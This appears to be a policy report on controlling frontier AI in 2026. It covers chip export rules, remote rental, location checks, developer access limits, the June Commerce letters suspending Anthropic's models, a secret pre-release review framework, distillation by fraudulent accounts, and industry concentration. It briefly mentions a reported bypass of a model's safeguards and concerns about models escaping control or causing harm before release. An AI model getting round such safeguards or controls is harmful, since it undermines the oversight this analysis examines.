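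Japan and the Netherlands had already taken similar steps. After talks with Washington in early 2023, Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment, and the Netherlands did the same for some of ASML's deep ultraviolet machines, which are a generation older than its extreme ultraviolet ones. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) suggests that the American equipment rules of October 2023 were in turn an attempt to match the Japanese and Dutch ones.

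The United States kept up the pressure with controls in December 2024 that covered certain foreign-made tools if they contained even one American chip, and BIS presumed that they all did. BIS exempted equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, which had controls of their own, but not from South Korea. A government could therefore spare its companies these BIS controls by restricting their exports itself. In September 2024 the Dutch government had already taken over the licensing of two older ASML models from BIS, so that ASML could apply for licences in The Hague.

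Broader political declarations have had less visible effect on licensing. In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of partner countries that cooperate on supply chains from minerals to chips and data centres. Its founding declaration, whose early signatories included Japan, South Korea, Israel and Singapore, is not binding. The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026, which the United States signed with nine partners, covers sensitive technologies and supply chains and is similar in form.

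Singapore was one of the nine. The licence rule that singled it out as a diversion risk went on public display the next day, although BIS had dated its announcement the 15th. The two decisions do not strictly conflict, because a sincere partner can still have smugglers. But signing did not get Singapore even the presumption of approval that the UAE has, and Israel's place in Pax Silica did not protect its chip designers. Other governments may conclude that a private deal with Washington is worth more than signing a declaration.

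Threats have probably been more persuasive. BIS warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, stricter licensing or a lower status in its country groups. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring companies to give notice before exporting American AI chips. A week before the November rule, its trade minister announced that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia has its own reasons to want this information, such as the strain on its electricity grid, but American licensing officers would want it too.

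### Smuggled, rented and licensed chips

Chinese companies have obtained controlled chips illegally, rented them legally and, at times, bought them with a licence. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a median estimate that smugglers had taken 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. So little is known about the smuggling that the estimates ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

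Prosecutions reveal only part of this trade. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At about $30,000 each, that would be roughly 5,300 chips, or less than 4% of the median estimate for a single year. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers worth about $390 million that might have contained Nvidia chips. Investigators suspected that the men had lied to suppliers about where the servers were going.

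Renting appears to have become a larger source of compute than smuggling. ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.2 million H100s in rented clusters is more than eight times the median smuggling estimate, though the rental figure is the stock in 2026 and the smuggling figure is the number of chips smuggled during 2024. A company that can rent chips openly in Malaysia has less reason to smuggle them, so if BIS limits rentals, some customers may return to smugglers. Smuggled chips are more expensive and come without manufacturer support, so the controls would still put those customers at a disadvantage.

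The controls do seem to hinder Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. The prediction that Moonshot would take twice as long between major releases without overseas computing supports this. Both companies kept producing strong models, however, and both sources had an interest in emphasising the obstacles Chinese developers had overcome.

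The effect of the controls is hard to isolate because American policy on direct sales to China kept changing. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 limits. It reversed course in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. In December Trump announced that he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25%. The H200's TPP is more than three times BIS's main threshold. BIS put the decision into the regulations in January 2026, requiring applicants to have the chips tested in the United States and capping sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers. A Chinese company could thus hope for a licence to install H200s in Shanghai, and a Malaysian data centre would later need a licence to rent the same chips to that company.

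Beijing has responded by discouraging dependence on American chips and imposing its own controls. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials urged companies to buy Chinese chips. In October China announced that foreign products containing as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value would need a Chinese export licence. It planned to review applications for advanced chip production case by case. The measure closely resembled the American method, applied to an industry in which China has the stronger position. China suspended it for a year in November 2025, when the United States suspended its rule on the affiliates of listed companies.

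### Checking where a chip is

Customs papers show where a chip was supposed to go, and inspectors can visit only a few sites. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location.

One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 150*t* kilometres away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres, so it could be in Johor. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds.

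The test can confirm that a chip is nearby but cannot prove that it is far away, because a congested network also delays replies. Inspectors would have to follow up on slow replies and on chips that stop replying. A smuggler who extracted a chip's key could also reply from a computer in Johor while the chip was in China. Doing this for thousands of chips would be much harder than forging a shipping document, so even an imperfect check would help.

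Nvidia has developed optional software that lets data-centre operators track the location of their chips. Compulsory checks would need more trust, since Chinese regulators already suspect American chips of containing hidden controls, and other foreign buyers might come to suspect the same. Location checks would also not prevent remote access, so a developer in Shenzhen could use 1,500 of Selat's H100s even if all of Selat's chips were where they should be.

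### International rules or American policy

These controls are arguably international rules. BIS publishes them, and a company in Taiwan can usually work out whether a sale needs a licence without asking anyone. They apply to American firms as well as foreign ones. Companies in many countries have stopped sales, questioned customers and redesigned products because of them. Japan and the Netherlands have written similar controls into their own laws, and these would stay in force if BIS repealed its version, unless the two countries chose to repeal theirs too.

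But these controls hardly restrain the United States, though a rule normally restrains its author to some extent. The administration left a published regulation unenforced for 18 months, allowed chips into China that it had previously refused, and took a share of the revenue. It suspended another control in exchange for Chinese concessions. The November rule also allows BIS to send an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company without public notice. And when BIS decides applications case by case, a company may know it needs a licence but have little idea whether it will get one.

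The controls therefore most resemble international rules in what they require of companies before a sale, such as classifying a chip and checking a customer. The United States still decides who may buy. Dutch and Japanese licensing slightly reduces that discretion for chip-making machines, because Washington needs those governments to cooperate. Malaysia has no comparable influence over AI chips. It can lobby in Washington, and Malaysian companies can send comments to BIS until 19 January, but BIS does not have to follow them.

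## Controlling who may use a frontier model

The US government decides which foreign buyers need permission for advanced chips, but developers decided almost alone who could use finished models until 12 June 2026. That day, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using its two newest models. Anthropic switched both off, and no customer could use either for two weeks. The order lasted 18 days. Developers now choose most of their own customers again, though the largest have voluntarily agreed to let officials review their strongest models before release.

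### Countries, owners and identity checks

OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the countries they serve, and neither list includes mainland China or Hong Kong. A developer can enforce its list by checking internet addresses, phone numbers and payment cards. A user in Shenzhen can often get around these checks by renting a server in Tokyo or buying an account from a reseller.

A large company can get around a list of supported countries by opening a subsidiary in one of them. In September 2025, Anthropic changed its terms to exclude any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever the organisation operates. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. No law required the change, though BIS already applied a similar test to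 chip buyers.

Other developers did not go as far as Anthropic. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) reports that Google permits use in Singapore and Hong Kong under policies that ban distillation. OpenAI serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its protections. According to the Financial Times, both developers had supplied Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to the Chinese military, but export law does not stop American developers from selling AI services to their subsidiaries. A company that Anthropic turned away could therefore legally buy a comparable model from a competitor, which limited what Anthropic could achieve by giving up those sales.

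Ownership rules work only if the developer knows who its customers are. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required organisations that want to use some of its advanced models through its API (the interface through which other software sends requests to a model) to verify themselves with a government identity document. Each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it harder for one person to open hundreds of accounts. But the document doesn't show who is paying its holder, so a barred company could hire people with acceptable documents to open accounts for it.

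### Release to chosen partners

Some models are useful enough to attackers that developers have released them in stages. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. If everyone had received the model at once, attackers could have used flaws before anyone fixed them. According to an opinion piece in UN Today, Anthropic gave about 40 technology firms and institutions access and usage credits through its Project Glasswing programme.

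Anthropic looked for organisations that build or maintain software that many others depend on. The partners it named included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. This was a sensible criterion, because when Apple fixes a flaw in its phones, it protects their owners in every country. But it also gave a head start to companies that were already powerful, most of them American. A foreign bank that Anthropic left out had nobody to appeal to, and UN Today objects that a private company made the choice without a government mandate or international oversight.

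On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it would add about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to the project. A week later it released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners, while Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public. Anthropic kept this division in September, when it made Fable 5.1 generally available but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The public version is now Claude Fable 5.2.

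OpenAI began with a more open method. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, launched in February 2026, let security professionals apply, verify their identity and then use its models with fewer refusals. A small security firm with no connections to the developer has a better chance of getting access this way than when the developer picks its partners. But OpenAI must vet many more applicants it does not know, and a skilled criminal with a respectable job may be hard to screen out.

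### A licence for model weights

BIS had tried to control frontier models before any of these programmes existed. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added category 4E091 to the list of controlled items, covering the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations on chips subject to American export rules. Simpson Thacher & Bartlett's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) explains that a company would have needed a licence to send such weights anywhere except a limited number of allied countries, and that BIS would have refused applications by default. BIS planned to ask the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy which models qualified.

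The category could include models that foreigners had trained abroad, because American rules covered the chips. Simpson Thacher & Bartlett give the example of a Chinese company that would have needed a licence to transfer its own model to another company in China. BIS would have had little chance of learning about such a transfer, let alone stopping it.

BIS had more influence over American cloud companies. Its *AI Diffusion Rule* listed, among other warning signs, requests to help train a covered model for certain foreign-owned customers. Such a customer could train a model in Virginia through an American subsidiary and then send the weights home. A cloud company that ignored the warning might have been liable for aiding the violation.

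Weights that a developer had published were exempt from the licence requirement. A developer would have needed a licence to send its weights to one bank in Brazil, but not to publish them for the whole world. Few developers would publish a frontier model just to avoid applying for a licence, but the exemption gave a company already inclined to publish one more reason to do so.

BIS never enforced 4E091, and its rule of 19 November 2026 removed the category, as Morrison Foerster notes. Even if BIS had fully enforced it, the category would not have affected people who only send requests to a model over the internet.

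### The letters of June 2026

Three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about the models. He required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either one, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Before the letter, researchers at Amazon had reported a way around some of Fable's safeguards.

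Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much this mattered. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that other public models could do the same work and that applying this standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration believed Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised concerns. The government published no evidence, so outsiders mostly had to rely on Anthropic's account.

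The letter's licence requirement depended on the user's nationality, which Anthropic could not check in real time. A French student in Boston needed a licence, while the American roommate sharing her internet connection did not. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone. National Law Review (2026) points out that many companies had built access to the models into their own software, sometimes with automatic selection of the newest model. The shutdown could therefore disable tools even at an American company with no foreign staff.

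On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for the organisations named in an annex. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that these were more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Anthropic said they operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick called them "trusted partners" and reserved the right to change the list at any time.

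| Dates | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public | Partners chosen by Anthropic |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | More than 100 American institutions |
| From 1 July | The public | American institutions first, with other partners to follow |

The second letter also exempted the foreign employees of approved institutions. A Brazilian engineer at an approved American bank could use Mythos 5 again, but a Brazilian bank could not. The government was now granting access by organisation, and nationality mattered much less than it had two weeks earlier.

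Foreign partners did not know when they would get Mythos back. Semafor reports that European officials were frustrated to be dependent on decisions in Washington. It also reports that American officials had worried about Mythos reaching partners too close to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company. South Korea is an American ally and had signed the Pax Silica declaration, but this did not prevent the concern. The State of AI newsletter *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5* reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode as a warning against relying too heavily on American technology.

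The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still coordinating with the government about restoring Mythos 5 to its other partners at home and abroad. The company no longer needed a licence to serve them, but it was evidently unwilling to do so without the government's agreement.

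### Is using a model an export?

The first letter was an is-informed letter, addressed to a single company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department sends such letters fairly regularly to American sellers of chips and chip-making equipment. They normally concern particular Chinese customers, and none before this one had covered every foreigner. A public rule often follows such letters.

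Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq (2026). The first was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Those services would plainly be interested in a model that can break into computer networks, so this concern had some basis. But it is hard to see how the regulation justified cutting off ordinary users in countries such as Denmark.

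It is also unclear whether a model counts as "technology" under export law. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, such as the drawings needed to build a missile engine. Lutnick did not identify any item that people needed Fable or Mythos to make. The regulations do mention "models" in their definition of technology, but Mondaq notes that the word has been there since at least 1996, when it could not have referred to frontier AI models.

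Even if a model is technology, the department had to show that letting someone use it is an export. American law treats the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt does not release technology, because the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release, and it had long advised cloud companies that remote computing fell outside its rules.

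The department's best reply is probably based on distillation. If a foreign company can reproduce much of a model's ability by collecting its answers, then unrestricted use comes close to handing over the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that showing a foreigner the version of an ordinary program that a computer runs is not an export under the same provision, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. This is a good argument as long as copying a model remains slow and incomplete, but it would be weaker if distillation became a cheap and reliable way to reproduce a frontier model.

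Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested treating each answer as the exported item. If a model gave a foreign user instructions for making a controlled missile part, those instructions would be technology, and the user would certainly have received them. But this theory would support controls on particular answers, and Lutnick's letter restricted whole models.

Category 4E091, the department's only published control on frontier models, was still formally in the regulations in June 2026. The department may have preferred a private letter because the category covered weights but not prompts.

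### A lawsuit without a ruling, and four promises

Legion LegalTech, an American customer that had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the court to cancel the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) describes Legion's claim that the department had exceeded the powers Congress gave it. Legion also argued that a model's answers are informational material, which Congress has protected from restriction under the president's emergency economic powers.

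Legion dropped the case once access returned, so no judge ruled on it. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, warned that every company building on American AI still faces the threat of arbitrary disruption. She was speaking for her client, but she is right that the legal question remains open. The government could send another such letter and withdraw it before a court could rule. Anthropic, which had the most to lose from the order, complied and negotiated.

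Those negotiations produced four promises, which Anthropic published on 30 June:

- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give the government early access to test both the model and its safeguards.
- It will quickly tell officials about serious misuse or ways around its safeguards, and let them test the fixes.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research on AI security.
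- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

DW adds that Lutnick's letter lifting the controls cited Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, so the first promise mainly expanded an existing arrangement. Still, one letter and two weeks of talks produced more specific testing commitments than the New Delhi declaration got from 87 countries. Only Anthropic made these commitments, and its main reason to keep them is the possibility of another letter.

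Anthropic's statement of 12 June supported giving governments the power to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute, but objected that this order met none of those conditions. With such a process, Anthropic would at least have known what evidence the government had and what the company needed to fix.

### The June order and the August framework

The administration had announced a voluntary system only ten days before the first letter. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, opens with a promise not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". It directed agencies to set up a process that would let developers show the government certain powerful models before releasing them. Selected partners would then get early access, partly to protect critical infrastructure.

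A May draft of the executive order gave the government up to 90 days to review a model before it went to other partners, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days. The signed order allows up to 30 and adds the Commerce Secretary to the officials who must be consulted.

OpenAI went through an improvised version of the process before the details existed. On 26 June, the day Mythos partly returned, it released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners at the government's request, having told officials who the partners were. OpenAI called this a short-term step towards wider release. As far as is known, it had received no licence requirement, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

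Officials presented the finished framework, with its secret criteria, to leading developers on 4 August. Nolan reports that a developer can volunteer a model for up to 30 days, in a form as close as possible to the planned release. Officials from several agencies then review it in a high-security environment that logs all access.

The framework apparently also limits how the developer's own staff can use the model during the review. This could matter more than the testing, because most rules start to apply only when a model reaches customers, and a dangerous model can do harm while it is still inside the company. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face involved an unreleased model. But a developer that uses its newest model to build the next one would lose up to a month of that model's help, which gives it a reason not to volunteer for the review.

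Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, so their developers avoid a month's delay, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models with apparent government approval. The exclusion also applies to the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most, though Alibaba would be unlikely to submit its models to an American security agency anyway. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely missing from the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the text published. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". That may be too strong because the review is voluntary, though the June letters gave developers a good reason to take part.

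The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Since then the administration has focused on the companies' internal controls through the White House Accord, which does not describe how the government chooses models for review. CNA reports that on 3 December the signatories also agreed to announce, by the end of the year, a process for keeping models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.

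More information could come from the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so the report is due by about the start of February 2027. A bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER Act would put oversight in a civilian agency, where the public could more easily question it. Like the Remote Access Security Act, the bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it before then.

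### Copying a model through its answers

A company that cannot obtain a model's weights can instead distil the model by training its own on the original's answers to many prompts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Four months later, in a letter to a US Senate committee, it accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges.

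The Alibaba figures average 1,160 exchanges per account. A programmer who sent 50 prompts a day would pass that in under a month, so each account could look ordinary. To detect the copying, a developer has to notice that thousands of accounts are sending related questions or using the same payment details.

Chip controls do little to stop a company from using a model's answers once it has them. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, Alibaba would have collected about 29 billion tokens. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on more than 500 times as many, so the answers could not replace the original training, but they would be plenty for fine-tuning. A data centre at BIS's new limit of 12 million TPP could fine-tune a model on all of them in about 16 hours, assuming the model uses 100 billion weights per token.

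These accusations come from a competitor, and outsiders cannot inspect the traffic behind them. In June, OpenAI suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation. This supports Anthropic's claim a little, although OpenAI is a competitor too. Even if all the exchanges took place, that would not show how much they improved the resulting models.

Distillation normally breaks a developer's terms of service, but it may not break any law. American copyright protects only works with a human author, so the developer may have no copyright in its model's answers. The developer can close accounts quickly, but suing a company in Hangzhou for breach of contract would be slow and might recover nothing. The US government has begun to treat distillation as a national security problem. A White House memorandum took that position in April 2026, and in July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent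 announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property that could lead to sanctions.

The Atlantic Council recommends that resellers and business customers disclose who ultimately owns them. It also recommends tracking the owners and officers of restricted companies, so that they cannot start again under a new name, and screening American investment in offensive AI. Its evidence comes from spyware, which dozens of countries agreed in 2013 to bring under export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Companies responded by setting up subsidiaries in places with weaker rules. The Israeli firm QuaDream, for instance, reached European customers through a subsidiary outside Israel.

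The comparison is useful but limited. Spyware companies wanted to evade the controls because they were the sellers, whereas an AI developer loses when someone distils its model and so has its own reasons to look for false accounts. But the developer also wants revenue, and may be reluctant to investigate thoroughly who owns a large customer in Singapore. The Atlantic Council suggests building on BIS's suspended rule about affiliates of listed companies.

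### Obligation, precision and who has a say

Access rules vary a great deal on the three dimensions of legalization and in what they have changed:

| Rule | Obligation | Precision | Who interprets it | Effect on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' terms on country and ownership | Contractual | Fairly high | The developer | Some customers use subsidiaries or competitors |
| Category 4E091 | Legal, but never enforced | High | BIS | None visible |
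| Letter of 12 June | Legal, with criminal penalties | High on what it banned, low on why | The Commerce Secretary | Both models off worldwide almost at once |
| August framework | None | Secret | Officials from several agencies | Hard to judge from outside |

The letter of 12 June changed conduct abroad faster than any declaration, code or standard on frontier AI. Anthropic could understand what it had to do, but the letter was very imprecise as a rule for the industry. No developer, including Anthropic, could tell from it how serious a weakness had to be before the government would act, or what would persuade the government to stop.

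Users of Fable 5 had no say in the June order, whereas BIS invited public comments on its November chip rule. A hospital in Seoul that relied on the model would have learned of the order when the model stopped working. South Korea's government could complain to Washington, but it could not check the evidence for the order.

The Commerce Department could fix part of this without Congress. Mondaq suggests that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security use 0Y521, a temporary category for newly controlled items, to publish the technical features that make a model a concern. Developers could then check a model before release, and foreign customers could see which models they might lose access to. The department would still have to establish that using a model is an export, and people outside the United States would have no vote on which models it controlled.

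## How concentration in a few firms helps and hinders

In June 2026 the Commerce Department took two frontier models away from customers around the world by writing to one company. Letters to three or four more companies would have covered nearly every other model of that class. Having so few developers makes it easier for governments to agree on rules with them and apply those rules, but it also gives each developer more influence over what the rules require.

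### Measuring the concentration

Four developers, all with headquarters in the United States, have led or shared the lead on indexes of AI capability since late 2024. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests, OpenAI and Google have traded the top score since then, and xAI was about level with the leader in July 2025. Other indexes weigh the tests differently, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was ahead in June 2026 on the one used in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). By September, the commentator Alberto thought the others would struggle to catch Anthropic and OpenAI (*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

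The supply chain is even more concentrated. The cluster figures below come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) by Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, and TSMC's share comes from the market researcher TrendForce. Nvidia's share is a rough estimate and would be higher if the estimate excluded the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own use.

| Layer | Leader | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
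| Largest clusters | xAI, whose Memphis site had about 200,000 chips in March 2025 | Companies owned about 80% of the computing power in known AI supercomputers |
| AI chip design | Nvidia | A little over 60% of installed AI computing power in early 2026 |
| Contract chipmaking | TSMC | About 70% of world revenue in mid-2025 |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML | 100% |

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) compares the AI supply chain with that of nuclear technology. The dual-use goods that nuclear exporters jointly control each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. He concludes that international governance can focus on five to ten companies, as long as AI progress continues to depend on enormous amounts of compute.

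Even that range may overstate the number of independent decision-makers. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter commentary, notes that Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI and that Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic. Google also owns part of Anthropic, so it profits when a competitor succeeds.

### Why a small group can act

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a few large firms often organise themselves when thousands of consumers with a common interest do not. Everyone in a group benefits from a shared good whether or not they helped pay for it, so each member is tempted to let others pay. In a small group, though, one member's share of the benefit may exceed the entire cost of providing it.

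Suppose a shared system for detecting stolen accounts would save AI developers 100 in total and cost 20 to build. With four equal firms, each would save 25, so any one of them could pay the full cost and still gain 5. With six equal firms, each would save only 16.7, and none would build the system alone. A firm acts alone when its share of the total benefit exceeds the full cost, which here requires fewer than five equal firms.

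The six could still share the cost. Each would pay 3.3 and gain 16.7, and everyone would notice if one of them failed to pay. Sixty firms could in principle make the same agreement, but they would take longer to reach it and might never notice a missing contribution. Unequal size also helps. If one of the six had 40% of the market, it would gain 40 and build the system alone, and its smaller rivals would benefit without paying.

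The example assumes that the firms receive the whole benefit. If a safety measure prevents harm worth 100, but only 10 of that would have fallen on developers, each of four equal firms gains 2.5. A monopolist would gain 10, which is still too little to justify spending 20. Most of the people a serious AI accident would hurt are not developers, so no degree of concentration would by itself give firms enough reason to prevent one.

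A developer that delays a model also loses customers to its rivals, which the example leaves out by treating the cost as fixed. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites work by Amanda Askell and others that describes the race on safety as a collective action problem: all would do better by cooperating, but each expects to gain by defecting. In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked every laboratory to pause its largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused.

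### The Frontier Model Forum

The developers' cooperation roughly follows Olson's logic. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Just Security lists Amazon and Meta as members too. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies had begun using the Forum to share information about distillation. If one company notices a network of false accounts, the others can look for it in their own records. Copying costs the developers money, so they receive most of the benefit of stopping it.

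The Forum has no public agreement to delay a dangerous model, and most of the benefit of such a delay would go to outsiders. Many of the people who build these models seem to doubt that their employers could reach an agreement without help. In July 2026 more than 1,200 staff at leading laboratories, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) lists the obstacles to a slowdown, including the fear of losing the lead to China, and reports that about 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI.

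### Who designs the tests and who can afford them

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. This can happen without bribery, because a regulator that lacks expertise has to ask the companies how their products work and may gradually adopt their view of what is reasonable.

Frontier AI is unusually exposed to this. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for federal law would have had a government centre develop its test methods with the companies being tested. Khan notes that testing requires access to models, up-to-date methods and specialist staff, most of which the companies have and the government lacks. She considers this a reason for the government to acquire them. With roughly five laboratories to assess, she thinks a government team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private auditors. Five companies are few enough for one well-funded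 team to know each in detail, an advantage of concentration that regulators have hardly used.

Private evaluators come from the same small circle as the developers. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says that METR, which takes no money from AI companies, has had funding from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. It also reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture $1 billion over five years to serve as an evaluator. METR's funding is weak evidence of bias, but payments like Accenture's would give any auditor a strong reason to keep its client happy.

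Smaller developers worry more about being shut out. When the administration presented its model-review framework in August 2026, only a handful of companies were present, according to Nolan. Companies that work with open-weight models did not know whether they could submit a model, what would happen if they did, or which "trusted partners" would receive the strongest models early. A start-up selling security software could lose its customers to a competitor chosen as a trusted partner and never learn why it was not chosen itself.

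Open-weight developers avoid the delay by staying outside the framework. Whether this hurts them depends on how much customers value a government review. A bank might insist on a reviewed model, while a video-game studio probably wouldn't care.

Rules can also favour large firms through their cost. Khan calls the audits in OpenAI's proposal a "tollbooth" that a start-up would meet just as it reached the frontier. If testing and auditing cost $10 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of its revenue on them, and one with $50 million would spend 20%. Belfield replies that a rule with a high compute threshold applies only to companies that can already pay for a frontier training run, and that compliance costs little compared with the run. This answers the objection only as long as the threshold rises with the compute used at the frontier.

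The design of a safety test can harm competition more than the cost of taking it. *The “Safety” Cartel* notes that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a rival's model passes it. A leading developer might sincerely recommend safeguards that work only for models kept on their developers' servers. If the test required them, every open-weight model would fail, regardless of how dangerous it was.

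### When one company says no

A rule that covers five developers depends heavily on each of them. If one of five equal developers leaves an industry code, the code no longer covers a fifth of the frontier, and the other four must decide whether to keep terms that a close competitor has dropped. A larger company can demand more for staying, while a small firm in an industry of thousands has no such leverage.

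Refusing a customer can have less effect than leaving a code of practice. In early 2026 Anthropic would not let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), the department cut its use of Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI said that it would supply its own models for use on classified networks. It claims to have much the same worries as Anthropic, though critics think its contract leaves wide room for military use. Anthropic lost the business, and the department had another supplier. A refusal by a monopolist, or by all the leading developers together, might have worked.

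The episode also shows how vulnerable the developers are to pressure from their own government. The US government is their customer, licenses the export of the chips they use abroad, and can call their executives to the White House, as it did for the accord of September 2026. If the developers were spread over ten countries, a foreign hospital that lost access to an American model could switch to a comparable one from elsewhere. At present its main alternative is an open-weight model that is some months behind.

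### What competitors may lawfully agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without hearing the companies' justification, including agreements to fix prices or limit output. A promise by competitors not to release products looks very much like an agreement to limit output.

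| Joint activity | Risk under American antitrust law |
|---|---|
| Sharing signs of attack, model vulnerabilities or incident reports | Low, if the companies leave out prices, customers and business plans |
| Running joint tests or research on safeguards | Usually low, if each company still decides for itself what to release |
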